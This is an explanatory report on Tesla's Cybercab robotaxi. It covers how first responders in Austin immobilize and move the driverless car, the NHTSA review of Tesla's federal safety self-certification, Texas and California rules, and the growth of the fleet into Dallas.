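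Tesla began preparing Austin's emergency services long before the Cybercab carried passengers. It had been in touch with the city since May 2024 and held its first training session that December, according to Notebookcheck. City officials said their autonomous vehicle working group had discussed the Cybercab with Tesla since October 2024, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). Before the launch, Tesla gave local crews written guides and training on crashes and other emergencies.

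Local crews completed more training on the cars within the first month. *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) reported on 30 September that they had recently finished it, with storms in the forecast. Tesla's *First Responder Information for Robotaxi* says other fire and police departments can request training in person or online.

Texas also requires operators to file a plan for working with first responders, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles handout *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026).

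### What the car should do without help

Ideally, a crew never has to touch the car. The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes Tesla's plan. If an emergency vehicle follows a Cybercab with lights and sirens on, the car should pull over at the first safe place. It should also obey clear hand signals from first responders and follow a path marked by cones.

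After a collision, the car should stop, park and turn off its self-driving mode where possible. It then unlocks the doors and starts a call between the cabin and Tesla's support staff, who can contact 911. If the airbags have gone off, it also rolls down the windows. Its hazard lights flash at about twice the normal speed, so a crew can tell from a distance that self-driving mode is off.

According to the plan, a Cybercab that has trouble with its data connection flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over. Tesla left this case out of its March letter to Senator Markey.

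Tesla is describing here how the car should behave, but a real emergency scene can be confusing. Axios reported that by early September, Austin had logged ten incidents or complaints about Tesla's self-driving cars since June 2025, seven of them about safety. In one, a car went the wrong way on a street that had temporarily become one-way. This is only one case, but it is relevant because police and firefighters often have to redirect traffic this way.

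### Stopping the car and getting people out

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), dated 8 June, starts from the assumption that a Cybercab might move at any time. It is quiet, so a crew can't tell by listening whether it is on. The guide gives four steps for immobilizing it:

1. Call Tesla's 24-hour support line and ask the staff to immobilize the car. Crews may also be able to talk to them through speakers on the pillars behind the doors.
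2. "Cage" the car by blocking it in front, behind and on both sides with things its cameras can see. If nobody at Tesla answers, do this first.
3. Chock the wheels.
4. Open a door and keep it open, or unbuckle a passenger's seat belt. Either should make the car park.

Only the first step needs Tesla, so a crew with no phone signal can still stop the car from driving away. But the guide warns crews to wait for Tesla to confirm that self-driving is off before they do much to the car. That is reasonable for a stalled car, but if someone inside is badly hurt, the crew may have to start work without confirmation and rely on the chocks and the open door to keep the car from moving.

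The doors swing outwards and upwards. A button on the pillar opens them from outside, and Tesla's staff can also open them remotely. If the power is out, someone has to reach in through the window and lift the inside handle all the way. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* says passengers can let themselves out with the same handle. Without power, the door is heavy and won't stay open, and its window may shatter if rolled up. If a crash has damaged the door, the springs that help lift it can fly out, so Tesla advises crews to use the other door if they can.

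To cut the power, crews look for the "First Responder Loop", a cable Tesla installs for this purpose. They cut it in two places and remove the piece in between so that the ends can't touch. This isolates the 400-volt battery under the cabin and cuts power to the airbag circuit. They then cut the negative cable of the smaller 48-volt battery, which powers components such as the doors and touchscreen, and wait two minutes.

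Reaching these cables may be the hardest part. The main loop and the 48-volt battery are under the hood, which Tesla's staff have to open remotely. If they can't, Tesla sends out a team. If the car has no 48-volt power, the crew can release the hood with an external 48-volt supply, but an ordinary 12-volt jump starter won't work. A second loop is behind the right-hand seat, and the crew can reach it by cutting through the interior trim.

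Cutting the 48-volt power disables the touchscreen, the powered seats and the speakers that connect to Tesla. It also sets the parking brake, so the crew can no longer push the car. Crews need to decide whether the car has to move before they cut the power.

If the doors won't open, rescuers have to cut through the body. Tesla marks areas they must avoid, including gas cylinders near the roof and the high-voltage cables. The door pillars are made of ultra-high-strength steel, and the thick hinges might take a long time to cut. The top of the battery casing is also the cabin floor, so rescuers must not push against it with their tools.

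Much of this applies to any modern electric car. A former volunteer firefighter who had handled more than 100 collisions read Tesla's document and commented under The Autopian's article that they saw nothing in it different from other electrified vehicles. A battery fire is a similar problem in all of them. Tesla expects one in a Cybercab to require 3,000 to 8,000 gallons of water, and the battery can take up to 24 hours to cool. The missing steering wheel matters most when nobody is hurt but the car is in the way.

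### Four ways to move a Cybercab

- **Remote operator:** Tesla's staff drive the car out of the way. This is the method Tesla mostly prefers, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*.
- **Touchscreen:** The responder calls Tesla and shows a badge to one of the car's cameras, and Tesla turns on the virtual joystick. From its layout, Jalopnik inferred that swiping up or down moves the car forward or back, and swiping sideways turns it. There are also buttons to stop and to honk.
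- **Pushing:** This works only over very short distances, with the car in neutral and its 48-volt power on. If the car needs to turn, someone turns the front tires by hand. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph.
- **Towing:** All four wheels have to be off the ground, preferably on a flatbed truck. The motor generates electricity when the wheels spin, and it can overheat and in rare cases start a fire.

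Tesla seems to have added to these instructions over the summer. The June guide covers pushing and towing but not the joystick. The manual Gizmodo quoted in September mentions "onboard vehicle controls" and a "Tow Mode". Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet*, a four-page summary, also instructs crews to ask Tesla's support staff for control before moving the car a short distance.

An officer may have to do all this at a busy intersection, in uniform, holding a badge up to a camera. Tesla needs the check to stop passersby from driving off in a Cybercab, but it adds a delay that officers don't face with an ordinary car.

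### The firefighters' objections

Training did not remove all concerns about the touchscreen. Matthew McElearney of the Austin Fire Department told NBC News in September that it "has some drawbacks" (Wilkins, 2026, *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*). He said it needs power, limits the car's speed and takes some training or finesse to use. He worried about someone trying to roll the car slowly with their fingertips, "and then it zigs when it's supposed to zag".

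Firefighters also wear thick gloves, and their hands get sweaty and dirty. *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026) noted that these concerns came up even though Austin's crews had already trained with Tesla.

Tesla's published procedures deal with some of these problems better than others:

| Objection | What Tesla offers | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
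| The touchscreen needs power | Crews can jump-start the 48-volt battery | Tesla advises against restoring power after a crash |
| Gloves, sweat or dust may interfere with it | A remote operator can move the car, or the crew can push it | Both need 48-volt power, and the operator also needs a data link |
| It takes finesse | Training in person or online | A firefighter may not use the joystick for months after training |
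| The car may be damaged | Crews can secure the wheels and put the car on dollies or a flatbed | The road stays blocked until the equipment arrives |
| It limits the car's speed | The procedures cover only short moves | Probably little, if the car only has to clear an intersection |

The speed limit is the weakest of the objections, because even at a walking pace of 3 mph, a car crosses a 60-foot intersection in about 14 seconds. Crews could easily spend longer than that on the phone with Tesla.

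A lack of power is much more serious because it disables several of the alternatives at once. Without power, the touchscreen doesn't work, the remote operator can't drive the car, and the parking brake is on. The crew then has to wait for towing equipment or drag the car aside and risk damaging it.

McElearney argued that federal regulators should require a steering wheel rather than let companies choose whether to include one. "We need the feds to step up to the plate on this," he told NBC. Wilkins presented this as a call from Texas firefighters, but McElearney is the only one he quotes. McElearney also had concerns about Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles.

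A steering wheel would clearly help if a Cybercab had stalled but still had power. Once Tesla had released the controls, a firefighter could get in and drive it away, even in gloves.

A steering wheel would help less if the car had no power. Tesla has built some Cybercabs with a wheel and pedals for testing, and its guide describes their steering as "steer-by-wire", meaning the wheel sends an electronic signal to the front tires instead of turning them through a metal shaft. Without electricity, neither the wheel nor the touchscreen would work. A federal rule that only required a steering wheel would therefore not solve the firefighters' most serious problem. The rule would also have to require steering that works without power, or some other way to release the brake and roll a dead car.

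### When a robotaxi blocks an ambulance

In March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked a road in Austin as crews responded to a shooting. A video shows an ambulance turning around, according to ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*. A police officer got into the car and told Waymo's remote operator that the car had to move because there was an active shooter.

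Robert Luckritz, head of the local ambulance service, Austin-Travis County EMS, said the agency had taken its concerns to Waymo. Captain Christa Stedman, an agency spokesperson, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that crews train for this kind of situation. She said this one was resolved quickly and did not significantly affect patient care.

This suggests trained crews can cope with one stopped car if the ambulance has room to turn around. On a narrow street, or with several cars in the way, the delay could be much longer. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked new state requirements for licensing and emergency plans to cases in which robotaxis had blocked first responders.

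One of Waymo's cars got in the way even though it had a steering wheel. A Cybercab in the same spot might be quicker to move, because Tesla's operators can drive it remotely. But if they are all busy or can't connect to it, the officer has fewer options than in a car with a steering wheel.

### Floods and power cuts

Storms make all of this harder because they can strand many cars at once. They can also disrupt the phone networks and block the roads that crews and Tesla need to rescue the cars.

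Flooding is a particular danger around Austin, where many roads dip through creek beds. Austin Homeland Security & Emergency Management's *Ready Central Texas* says that as little as 12 inches of running water can move a vehicle, and warns people not to drive around flood barricades. Cameras can see that a road is wet, but they can't easily judge the water's depth from its surface. People can't either, though a local driver may remember that a certain crossing always floods. Tesla could partly make up for the lack of a local driver by removing crossings known to flood from the cars' routes before a storm.

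If a Cybercab drove into deep water and lost its 48-volt power, remote staff could not back it out and nobody could push it, so a crew would have to winch it out. Following Tesla's guide, the crew would then disable the car, raise its front by about a foot to drain the battery, and check the battery for hot spots. Because a soaked battery can catch fire later, the car has to be stored at least 50 feet from buildings and other vehicles. One such car is manageable, but several would take up crews and tow trucks that other people needed.

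Power cuts turn off traffic signals, and Texas law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as a stop sign. This rule is harder to program for large intersections, where drivers also have to work out whose turn it is, often by watching each other. Signals may also flash red during a fault, which also means drivers must treat the signal as a stop sign. One complaint in Austin's log was about a Tesla that ran a flashing red light.

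In December 2025, a large blackout in San Francisco left some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic signals. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came slowly, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

A Cybercab fleet could have the same weakness. Remote operators who can easily handle a few stuck cars on a normal day might not keep up with dozens in a storm, when first responders would also be calling Tesla for help. Tesla's safest option is probably to take the cars off the road before the worst weather arrives, while they can still drive themselves to a parking lot.

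## Why are federal regulators reviewing the Cybercab, and what does Texas require?

Federal regulators want to know how Tesla could certify that a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets safety standards written for human drivers. Their review does not concern crashes. Texas separately regulates whether a company may run driverless cars on its roads.

### How a carmaker certifies its own car

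In the European Union, a public authority has to approve a new model before anyone can sell it. The United States relies on self-certification, which works roughly like this:

1. NHTSA publishes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for brakes, lights, mirrors and so on.
2. The carmaker works out which standards apply to its model and checks that the car meets them, using physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis.
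3. It puts a label on each car certifying that the car complies.
4. It can then start selling. NHTSA may test the car or ask for the evidence later, and the carmaker has to recall cars that turn out not to comply.

A company may not certify a car if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important way. The law also prohibits introducing a car into interstate commerce if it doesn't meet the standards, even if the car isn't sold, so Tesla can't easily argue that the rules don't apply to Cybercabs it keeps for its own taxi service.

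The second step causes the trouble. NHTSA wrote many of its standards on the assumption that someone would be sitting behind a steering wheel, and five of them are especially awkward for the Cybercab:

| Standard | Subject | Why it is awkward for a Cybercab | Rule change as of summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls, warning lights and displays | It is about what a driver can reach and see | Planned |
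| 102 | Shift position, such as park or reverse | There is no driver to read the display | Proposed |
| 108 | Lights and turn signals | Turning the steering wheel back should cancel the signal | Planned |
| 111 | Mirrors and rearview image | The car has no mirrors | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes | The driver should apply them with a foot control | Proposed |

### The exemption that Tesla did not seek

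A carmaker whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption under a rule called Part 555. It has to argue that the vehicle is safe without the missing equipment, and it can sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

Zoox first tried the approach Tesla has chosen. In 2022 it self-certified its carriage-like robotaxi, which also has no manual controls. NHTSA questioned the certification, and Zoox agreed to seek an exemption after a standoff of about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

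Zoox asked for an exemption from parts of eight standards, and NHTSA (2026) invited public comments on the request in March. The exemption took effect on 31 July, according to the Federal Register (2026). It lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years and charge for rides, but also puts the company under closer federal oversight.

WardsAuto reported that Tesla had not applied for an exemption when the review began. Tesla's Lars Moravy had already said the 2,500 cap did not apply to the Cybercab, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

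The exemption cap of 2,500 vehicles a year would not have limited Tesla in 2026, since NHTSA estimated that there were about 1,000 Cybercabs in September. But the cap is too low for the mass production Musk has in mind. Applying for an exemption would also have weakened Tesla's position that the Cybercab already meets the rules.

### What NHTSA is examining

NHTSA opened the review on 3 September, the day of the launch, and announced it on Friday 4 September. It is an audit query (AQ26002), an inquiry into how a company has met its legal duties.

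NHTSA wrote in its one-page opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), that it would examine "the process and technical data on which Tesla relied" and whether Tesla had decided that some standards did not apply to the car. The document mentions no crashes, injuries or driving errors. Condon reported that Tesla did not comment to the Associated Press.

The estimate of 1,000 cars also comes from this page. It is far above the 45 that Tesla had registered in Texas, so NHTSA was probably counting cars that Tesla had built but not yet put into service.

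A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA followed up with a special order. Unlike an audit query, a special order legally requires a company to answer, as Lambert explained in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026). A Tesla officer had to swear that the company had searched its records diligently and that its answers were complete and correct.

The order contains 21 requests. In NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), the agency told Tesla to explain, among other things:

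- how many Cybercabs it has, where they run, what limits apply to their speed, roads and operating hours, and how it plans to expand
- which standards it certified the car to, and how it chose them
- which standards it thinks do not apply to a car without a human driver, and why
- whether it relied on tests, simulations or analysis for each standard, and whether any results suggested that the car does not comply
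- how the car meets particular requirements for displays, turn signals, mirrors and the rearview image

NHTSA also asked whether a person can drive a Cybercab with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. The answers could decide part of the case. Some of Tesla's test cars have a wheel and pedals, and NHTSA was careful to write that the cars in service lack "permanently attached" controls.

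If Tesla certified the car with a removable steering wheel and pedals in place, then took them out before it carried passengers, the car might have met more of the standards when it was certified. But federal law forbids a manufacturer to disable equipment it installed to meet a standard, and NHTSA told Tesla to explain how removing the controls would comply with that law. NHTSA considered it possible that Tesla had removed the controls after certification, but its questions don't prove it.

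### Penalties, deadlines and Tesla's answer

Lambert reported that Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million. That is the maximum for failing to answer the order fully and truthfully, regardless of whether the car complies. The fine accumulates at up to $27,874 a day, so a single continuing violation would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum. Anyone who falsifies or withholds information could face a more serious penalty of up to 15 years in prison.

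Tesla's answers were originally due on 30 September. NHTSA extended the deadline to 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). When that article appeared on 23 October, the agency had not announced any finding that the Cybercab violates the standards.

Tesla answered the 21 questions, but the public version of its response contains no information, as Rivers reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026) on 6 November. Companies often ask regulators to keep test data and designs confidential, so this isn't evidence that Tesla has something to hide. But whether a standard applies to a car is largely a legal question, and it is hard to see why all of Tesla's reasoning on it should be a trade secret. Without the answers, outsiders can't tell, for example, whether Tesla claims to meet the mirror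 standard or claims it doesn't have to.

NHTSA had not announced a result from its audit query by early December. Tesla has been able to keep running and adding Cybercabs because an audit query doesn't require the company to take cars off the road.

### How the review could end

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reasoning, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes, and other companies will probably try the same approach. Zoox would have particular reason to complain, because it accepted a cap on a similar vehicle.

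If NHTSA decides the car does not comply, Tesla would normally have to recall it and fix the problem. A software update might be enough to fix a missing display, but a missing brake pedal would be much harder to fix in a car designed without one. Tesla could also fight the decision, and Outlook Business reported that the dispute could reach the courts.

Tesla has a fallback that Zoox did not have in 2022. This summer NHTSA announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the usual public comment period ends, to let companies seek exemptions for vehicles they have already built. Tesla could therefore apply for an exemption for its existing Cybercabs instead of scrapping or rebuilding them, but it would be subject to the 2,500 cap until the standards changed.

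The near-term threat is therefore probably greater to Tesla's plans for mass production than to its few hundred cars in Austin. NHTSA's leaders have repeatedly said they want driverless cars on the road, and the agency would have little reason to refuse Tesla an exemption just after granting one to Zoox, if Tesla could make a similar safety case.

### A separate complaint about school zones

NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It received the petition, which links to three videos as evidence, on 23 September and opened a file on it, numbered DP26010, on 9 October.

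Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a possible defect, and the agency must first decide whether to grant the request. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. The evidence is thin so far, but the alleged speeding could hurt a child, unlike a missing turn signal lever in a car with no driver.

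### Will new federal rules settle the matter?

NHTSA is already rewriting the standards that cause Tesla trouble. When it announced the review, the agency said it had begun eight rulemakings over the past year, on subjects including brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors, and hoped to finish them "in the coming months". It said the existing standards remain in force until then.

A federal agency usually publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments and then issues a final rule, which can easily take more than a year. As of this summer, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency had proposed new versions of the standards for shifting, windshield defrosting and wiping, tire labels and brakes. It had only announced plans to change the standards for controls and displays, lighting, mirrors,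 stability control, sun visors and warning labels.

The special order includes detailed questions on standards 101, 102, 108 and 111. NHTSA had published a proposal for only one of them, the shifting standard, so Tesla may have to wait longest for the changes it needs most. New rules would not automatically excuse a false certificate for a car built under the old ones, though NHTSA might see less reason to pursue it.

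NHTSA finalized an earlier change in 2022, when it amended its crash protection standards to suit cars without a steering wheel or a driver's seat. That helps Tesla with the rules on airbags and seats, but not with those on mirrors or brake pedals.

Federal policy is moving away from the steering-wheel requirement that McElearney of the Austin Fire Department wanted, but NHTSA plans new guidance on how driverless cars should deal with emergency crews and on remote assistance. It last updated its guidance in 2017, and companies are not legally required to follow such guidance.

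A much larger gap is that no existing federal standard tests how well a car's software drives, so a Cybercab could meet all of them and still handle left turns poorly. NHTSA has started work on performance standards for self-driving cars and is supporting a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for them.

### Does the Cybercab comply?

Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all *applicable* standards, so its claim depends on which standards apply. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself. On safety grounds, this is quite convincing, since a car with no driver doesn't need a mirror to show the driver what is behind it. NHTSA evidently agrees that some of the rules are out of date, since it is changing them.

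On an earnings call before the launch, Moravy said Tesla had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years. He described the agency as a partner but stopped short of saying they were "in lockstep". Axios saw Tesla's strategy as a bet that its interpretation of the rules will hold up, or that the rules will change before the disagreement does any damage.

NHTSA has read some of the old standards flexibly before. In 2016 it told Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, that it would treat the software as the "driver" under certain standards. But the brake standard requires a control operated by foot, so NHTSA said Google would still need a rule change or an exemption for that.

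NHTSA's recent statements also count against Tesla. The agency wrote this summer that once the new standards are complete, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary", which implies that it thinks they are often necessary now. And it granted Zoox relief from parts of eight standards, which Zoox would not have needed if those standards didn't apply to cars without drivers.

The comparison with Zoox is inexact because Zoox's vehicle has a different layout, and Tesla may have met some requirements that Zoox did not, such as by showing the shift position on its touchscreen. Tesla may also have test results that nobody outside the company and NHTSA has seen. Based on public information, though, Tesla has a better argument for changing the rules than for claiming it already meets them.

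The case for a review is strong whichever side is right. Self-certification is the normal route for every carmaker, as Stan noted in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026), and the dispute is over its limits. The system depends on companies applying the rules honestly without prior approval. If a company could ignore any standard it considered outdated and nobody checked, the standards would bind only its more cautious competitors.

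### What Texas requires

A Texas law passed in 2025 requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The state does not approve the design of driverless cars.

To get state authorization, the company has to declare that its cars can obey traffic laws, record data, and reach a safe stop if the self-driving system fails. It also has to confirm that the cars are insured and registered and that the self-driving system complies with federal law. The state relies on these statements, and its inspectors do not road-test each model in Austin's traffic.

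The company must also file its plan for first responders, a new requirement that EMS1 reported in June. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization if it finds that a company's cars endanger the public. Texas had no comparable permit before these rules.

The authorization requirement took effect on 28 May 2026. Tesla was on the state's register of operators by then, so it seems to have been authorized more than three months before the first public Cybercab ride. Its registered cars were Model Ys at the time, but it could add Cybercabs later by registering them.

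The federal review could still affect Tesla's position in Texas because state law refers to federal safety standards. If NHTSA rejected the Cybercab's certification, Texas officials would have grounds to question whether Tesla's declarations were still true. The state can also suspend an operator for dangerous driving without waiting for NHTSA to act.

Austin has much less power because a 2017 state law bars cities from regulating self-driving cars. The city cannot cap the number of Cybercabs, require a steering wheel or charge Tesla for a local permit. It can train its crews, log incidents and complain to Tesla or the state. City officials have to deal with a robotaxi that goes the wrong way down a temporarily one-way street, but they cannot suspend the service.

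### What California would require

Launching in California would take longer because a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them to the public. To carry paying passengers in driverless cars, it also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. Waymo has been through this process, while Tesla still uses human drivers in the Bay Area.

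The Cybercab has no steering wheel for a test driver to use, so Tesla would presumably have to do the early testing in Model Ys or in Cybercabs with temporary controls. California also requires a company to certify, before public deployment, that its cars meet the federal standards or have an exemption from them, so Tesla would face the same question there that NHTSA is asking.

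## How did Tesla expand the service from October?

Tesla kept adding Cybercabs during the federal review. It had 45 on the Texas register of automated vehicles the evening before the September launch and 1,107 by the end of November. But in early December, passengers could still order a Cybercab in only two cities, Austin and Dallas.

### Were more than 300 Cybercabs serving Austin?

Tesla announced on 10 October that more than 300 Cybercabs were serving Austin, eight times as many as about a month earlier. On 14 October, one of its Chinese social media accounts repeated both figures and named Dallas as the next city, according to a short Chinese news item, 界面新闻's *特斯拉Cybercab将在美国得州达拉斯投入运营* (2026).

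The first figure is barely consistent with the state's registration data, which listed 319 Cybercabs in all of Texas. It would mean that at least 94 percent of them were serving Austin, leaving fewer than 20 for repairs, testing and the coming launch in Dallas. Such a high share is more plausible if Tesla counted every car it had approved to carry passengers in Austin, including those charging or in the workshop, than if it counted only cars on the road at the same time.

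The second figure implies that about 38 Cybercabs were in service at the beginning (300 divided by 8 is 37.5). That is quite plausible, because Tesla had registered 45 by then, up from 7 a few days earlier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *3周内增长约7倍* (2026). Tesla can't simply have compared registrations, which had grown about sevenfold. An eightfold increase from 45 would have been 360, more than the state had on its list.

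Both figures are therefore believable, but only Tesla knows how many of its cars were in service. The rise was eightfold partly because it started from only 38 cars, but adding some 260 in about a month was still a real change for a service that had kept around 40 in Austin for much of the previous year.

### Registered, deployed and available cars

People who argue about the size of Tesla's fleet often use three different numbers:

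- **Registered cars** are on the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' list. Tesla adds them itself, and it can list a car well before that car picks anyone up.
- **Deployed cars** are the ones Tesla has put into the taxi service. Tesla's "more than 300" was a count of this kind.
- **Available cars** are free to take a new passenger right now. This is the number that matters to someone waiting on a corner.

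Suppose Tesla has deployed 300 cars and a fifth of them are charging, being cleaned or under repair, which leaves 240 on the road. If 60 percent of those are carrying passengers or driving to a pickup, only 96 are available for new riders. These percentages are made up, but any busy taxi fleet would have far fewer cars available than deployed.

The public counts from this autumn measure different things, so they don't form a single growth curve:

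| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 45 | Registered in Texas |
| 10 October | More than 300 | Serving Austin, according to Tesla |
| Around the same time | 319 | Registered in Texas |
| End of October | 573 | Registered in Texas |
| 17 November | 773 | Registered in Texas |
| 29 November | 1,107 | Registered in Texas |
| 29 November | 518 | Logged by riders |

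Tesla registers cars in batches. The total stayed at 573 from the end of October until the afternoon of 17 November, when Tesla added 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla added another 285 cars on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, but this does not necessarily mean they began service that day.

金融界's *特斯拉得州Cybercab注册量达1107辆，感恩节单日注册285辆* (2026), a machine-written market report, suggests that registrations are still a fairly good guide to the pace of expansion. This is probably right over several months, since Tesla has little reason to keep registering cars it doesn't intend to use, but the number is nearly useless over a week or two. The register also doesn't show which city a car is for, which has mattered more since Cybercabs reached Dallas.

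*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 registered cars, or 47 percent, by the end of November. The number in service could be higher, since riders don't report every car, or lower if Tesla had withdrawn some of the 518. Tesla had not updated its own October figure by then.

Tesla's driverless cars, including Model Ys, had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to the company's third-quarter results, and 10 million by early December, as 新浪汽车 reported. They could not have driven that far if they had mostly sat in parking lots. In one week of the autumn, they drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars did, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

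Tesla's Model Y fleet on the Texas register also grew, from 375 cars at the start of September to 734 in mid-November. Including Cybercabs, Tesla then had 1,507 cars registered in the state, compared with Waymo's 1,321. In late May, Tesla had 42 and Waymo had 577. Tesla first passed Waymo on 10 November, then briefly lost the lead.

### What Tesla said about production

Tesla published its third-quarter results on 21 October. It put its installed capacity for Cybercabs in Texas at more than 125,000 a year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a report for the Chinese company Tencent.

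Installed capacity is what a production line could make if it ran as planned, and Tesla's actual output was much lower. The company built 464,391 vehicles in the quarter, of which 457,387 were Model 3s and Model Ys, leaving 7,004 for all other models, including the Cybertruck. If the total includes Cybercabs, Tesla built at most about 7,000 of them in three months, compared with a capacity of more than 31,000. The true number was probably well below 7,000.

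On the earnings call that day, an investor asked about self-driving in customers' cars, and Tesla's Lars Moravy replied that the Cybercabs built in Texas were all going "to our own internal Robotaxi fleet", according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy one in November, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, but the taxi service still had priority for the cars.

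Musk said on the same call that customers wanted Teslas faster than the company could build them. Tesla named battery supply as a limit on its car production in general, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports Four-Year High in Passenger-Vehicle Backlog; Cites Battery Limits* (2026). A battery shortage could also hold back the Cybercab if it has to compete with the Model Y for batteries, though a small two-seater needs less battery for the same range.

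Tesla has since announced plans to wind down Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for Cybercabs. It also plans to spend 3 billion euros on its factory near Berlin, including a new plant that could make up to a million Cybercabs a year after production starts there in 2029.

Musk has said he eventually wants two million Cybercabs in the United States. At 125,000 a year, the Texas factory would need 16 years to build that many, even if none wore out. In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari advised some skepticism about the two million target because Tesla has a record of missing big targets. That seems right, and for the next year it is more useful to ask how quickly Tesla can put the cars it already has into service.

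### Dallas, Miami and the cities after them

By 19 November people in Dallas could order a Cybercab, as Tesla had promised. CultureMap Dallas' *Tesla’s driverless Cybercabs are preparing to hit the roads in Dallas* (2026) reported on 13 October that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had said the Cybercab was coming there "soon". On the earnings call eight days later, he said the service would start the following month. In mid-November, a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot, with more on a car transporter nearby.

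This forecast was much more precise than most of Musk's, and it came true within about four weeks. But Tesla made it only after it had plenty of cars and months of experience in Dallas, where Model Ys had been carrying passengers since April. By 18 October they had driven 608,130 miles there without a safety monitor, more than in any other city except Austin.

Tesla's plans for other cities are harder to judge. *Tesla expande Cybercab para Dallas e outras cidades* (Rockweew, 2026), a Brazilian report from the day after the call, said the Cybercab would reach Dallas and other cities before the end of 2026. By Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Dallas was the only addition. Musk said at the meeting that service in Miami would start soon. Tesla planned to start there in December and then expand to Las Vegas and Arizona, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (每经网, 2026), a Chinese report on the meeting.

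| Place | What Tesla said about the Cybercab | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Soon" on 13 October, then November | In service by 19 November |
| Miami | December | Model Ys only |
| Las Vegas and Arizona | Next after Miami | No start date |
| Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa and Orlando | Other cities to follow in 2026 | Model Ys only |
| San Francisco Bay Area | No date for a driverless service | Cars with human drivers |

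If Miami opens on time, Tesla will finish the year with Cybercabs in three cities. That would roughly match what it said in October, although its phrase "other cities" suggested more than one after Dallas.

Excluding the Bay Area, the wider Robotaxi service grew from six cities at the Cybercab launch to eight by mid-November, all in Texas or Florida. Las Vegas and Arizona would take Tesla into new states, where it will have competition. Uber and Motional, a self-driving company backed by Hyundai, removed the safety drivers from their Las Vegas robotaxis at the start of December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

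Sightings of parked Teslas have not reliably shown where the service will open next. On 2 September, Paxton pointed to photographs of 25 Tesla robotaxis in Tampa and 17 in Bellevue, Washington, as signs of rapid growth. Eleven weeks later, Tampa still had only Model Ys in service and Bellevue had no service. The 50 cars in the Dallas parking lot were a more reliable sign because Tesla had already said when it would start there.

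### Did the service get better for riders?

More cars should shorten the wait, but less than proportionally. If cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest free one is about 1 ÷ (2√d), where d is the number of free cars per square mile. Tesla therefore needs four times as many free cars to halve the distance, and an eightfold increase cuts it by a factor of about 2.8.

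Austin's service area was about 245 square miles in March, when Tesla had around 40 cars there. If the share of idle cars were the same as in the earlier example, 13 of the 40 would be free, and the nearest would be about 2.2 miles away on average. With 300 cars, 96 would be free and the average distance would fall to about 0.8 miles. On city streets, that could easily cut a rider's wait by five minutes or more.

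This calculation leaves out other things that affect real waits. If shorter waits attract more riders, more of the cars will be busy. Cybercabs also covered only parts of Austin at launch, so people elsewhere did not benefit directly, though they may have found more Model Ys free. Tesla's October announcement gave the number of cars but not waiting times, which would have been a much better measure of the service.

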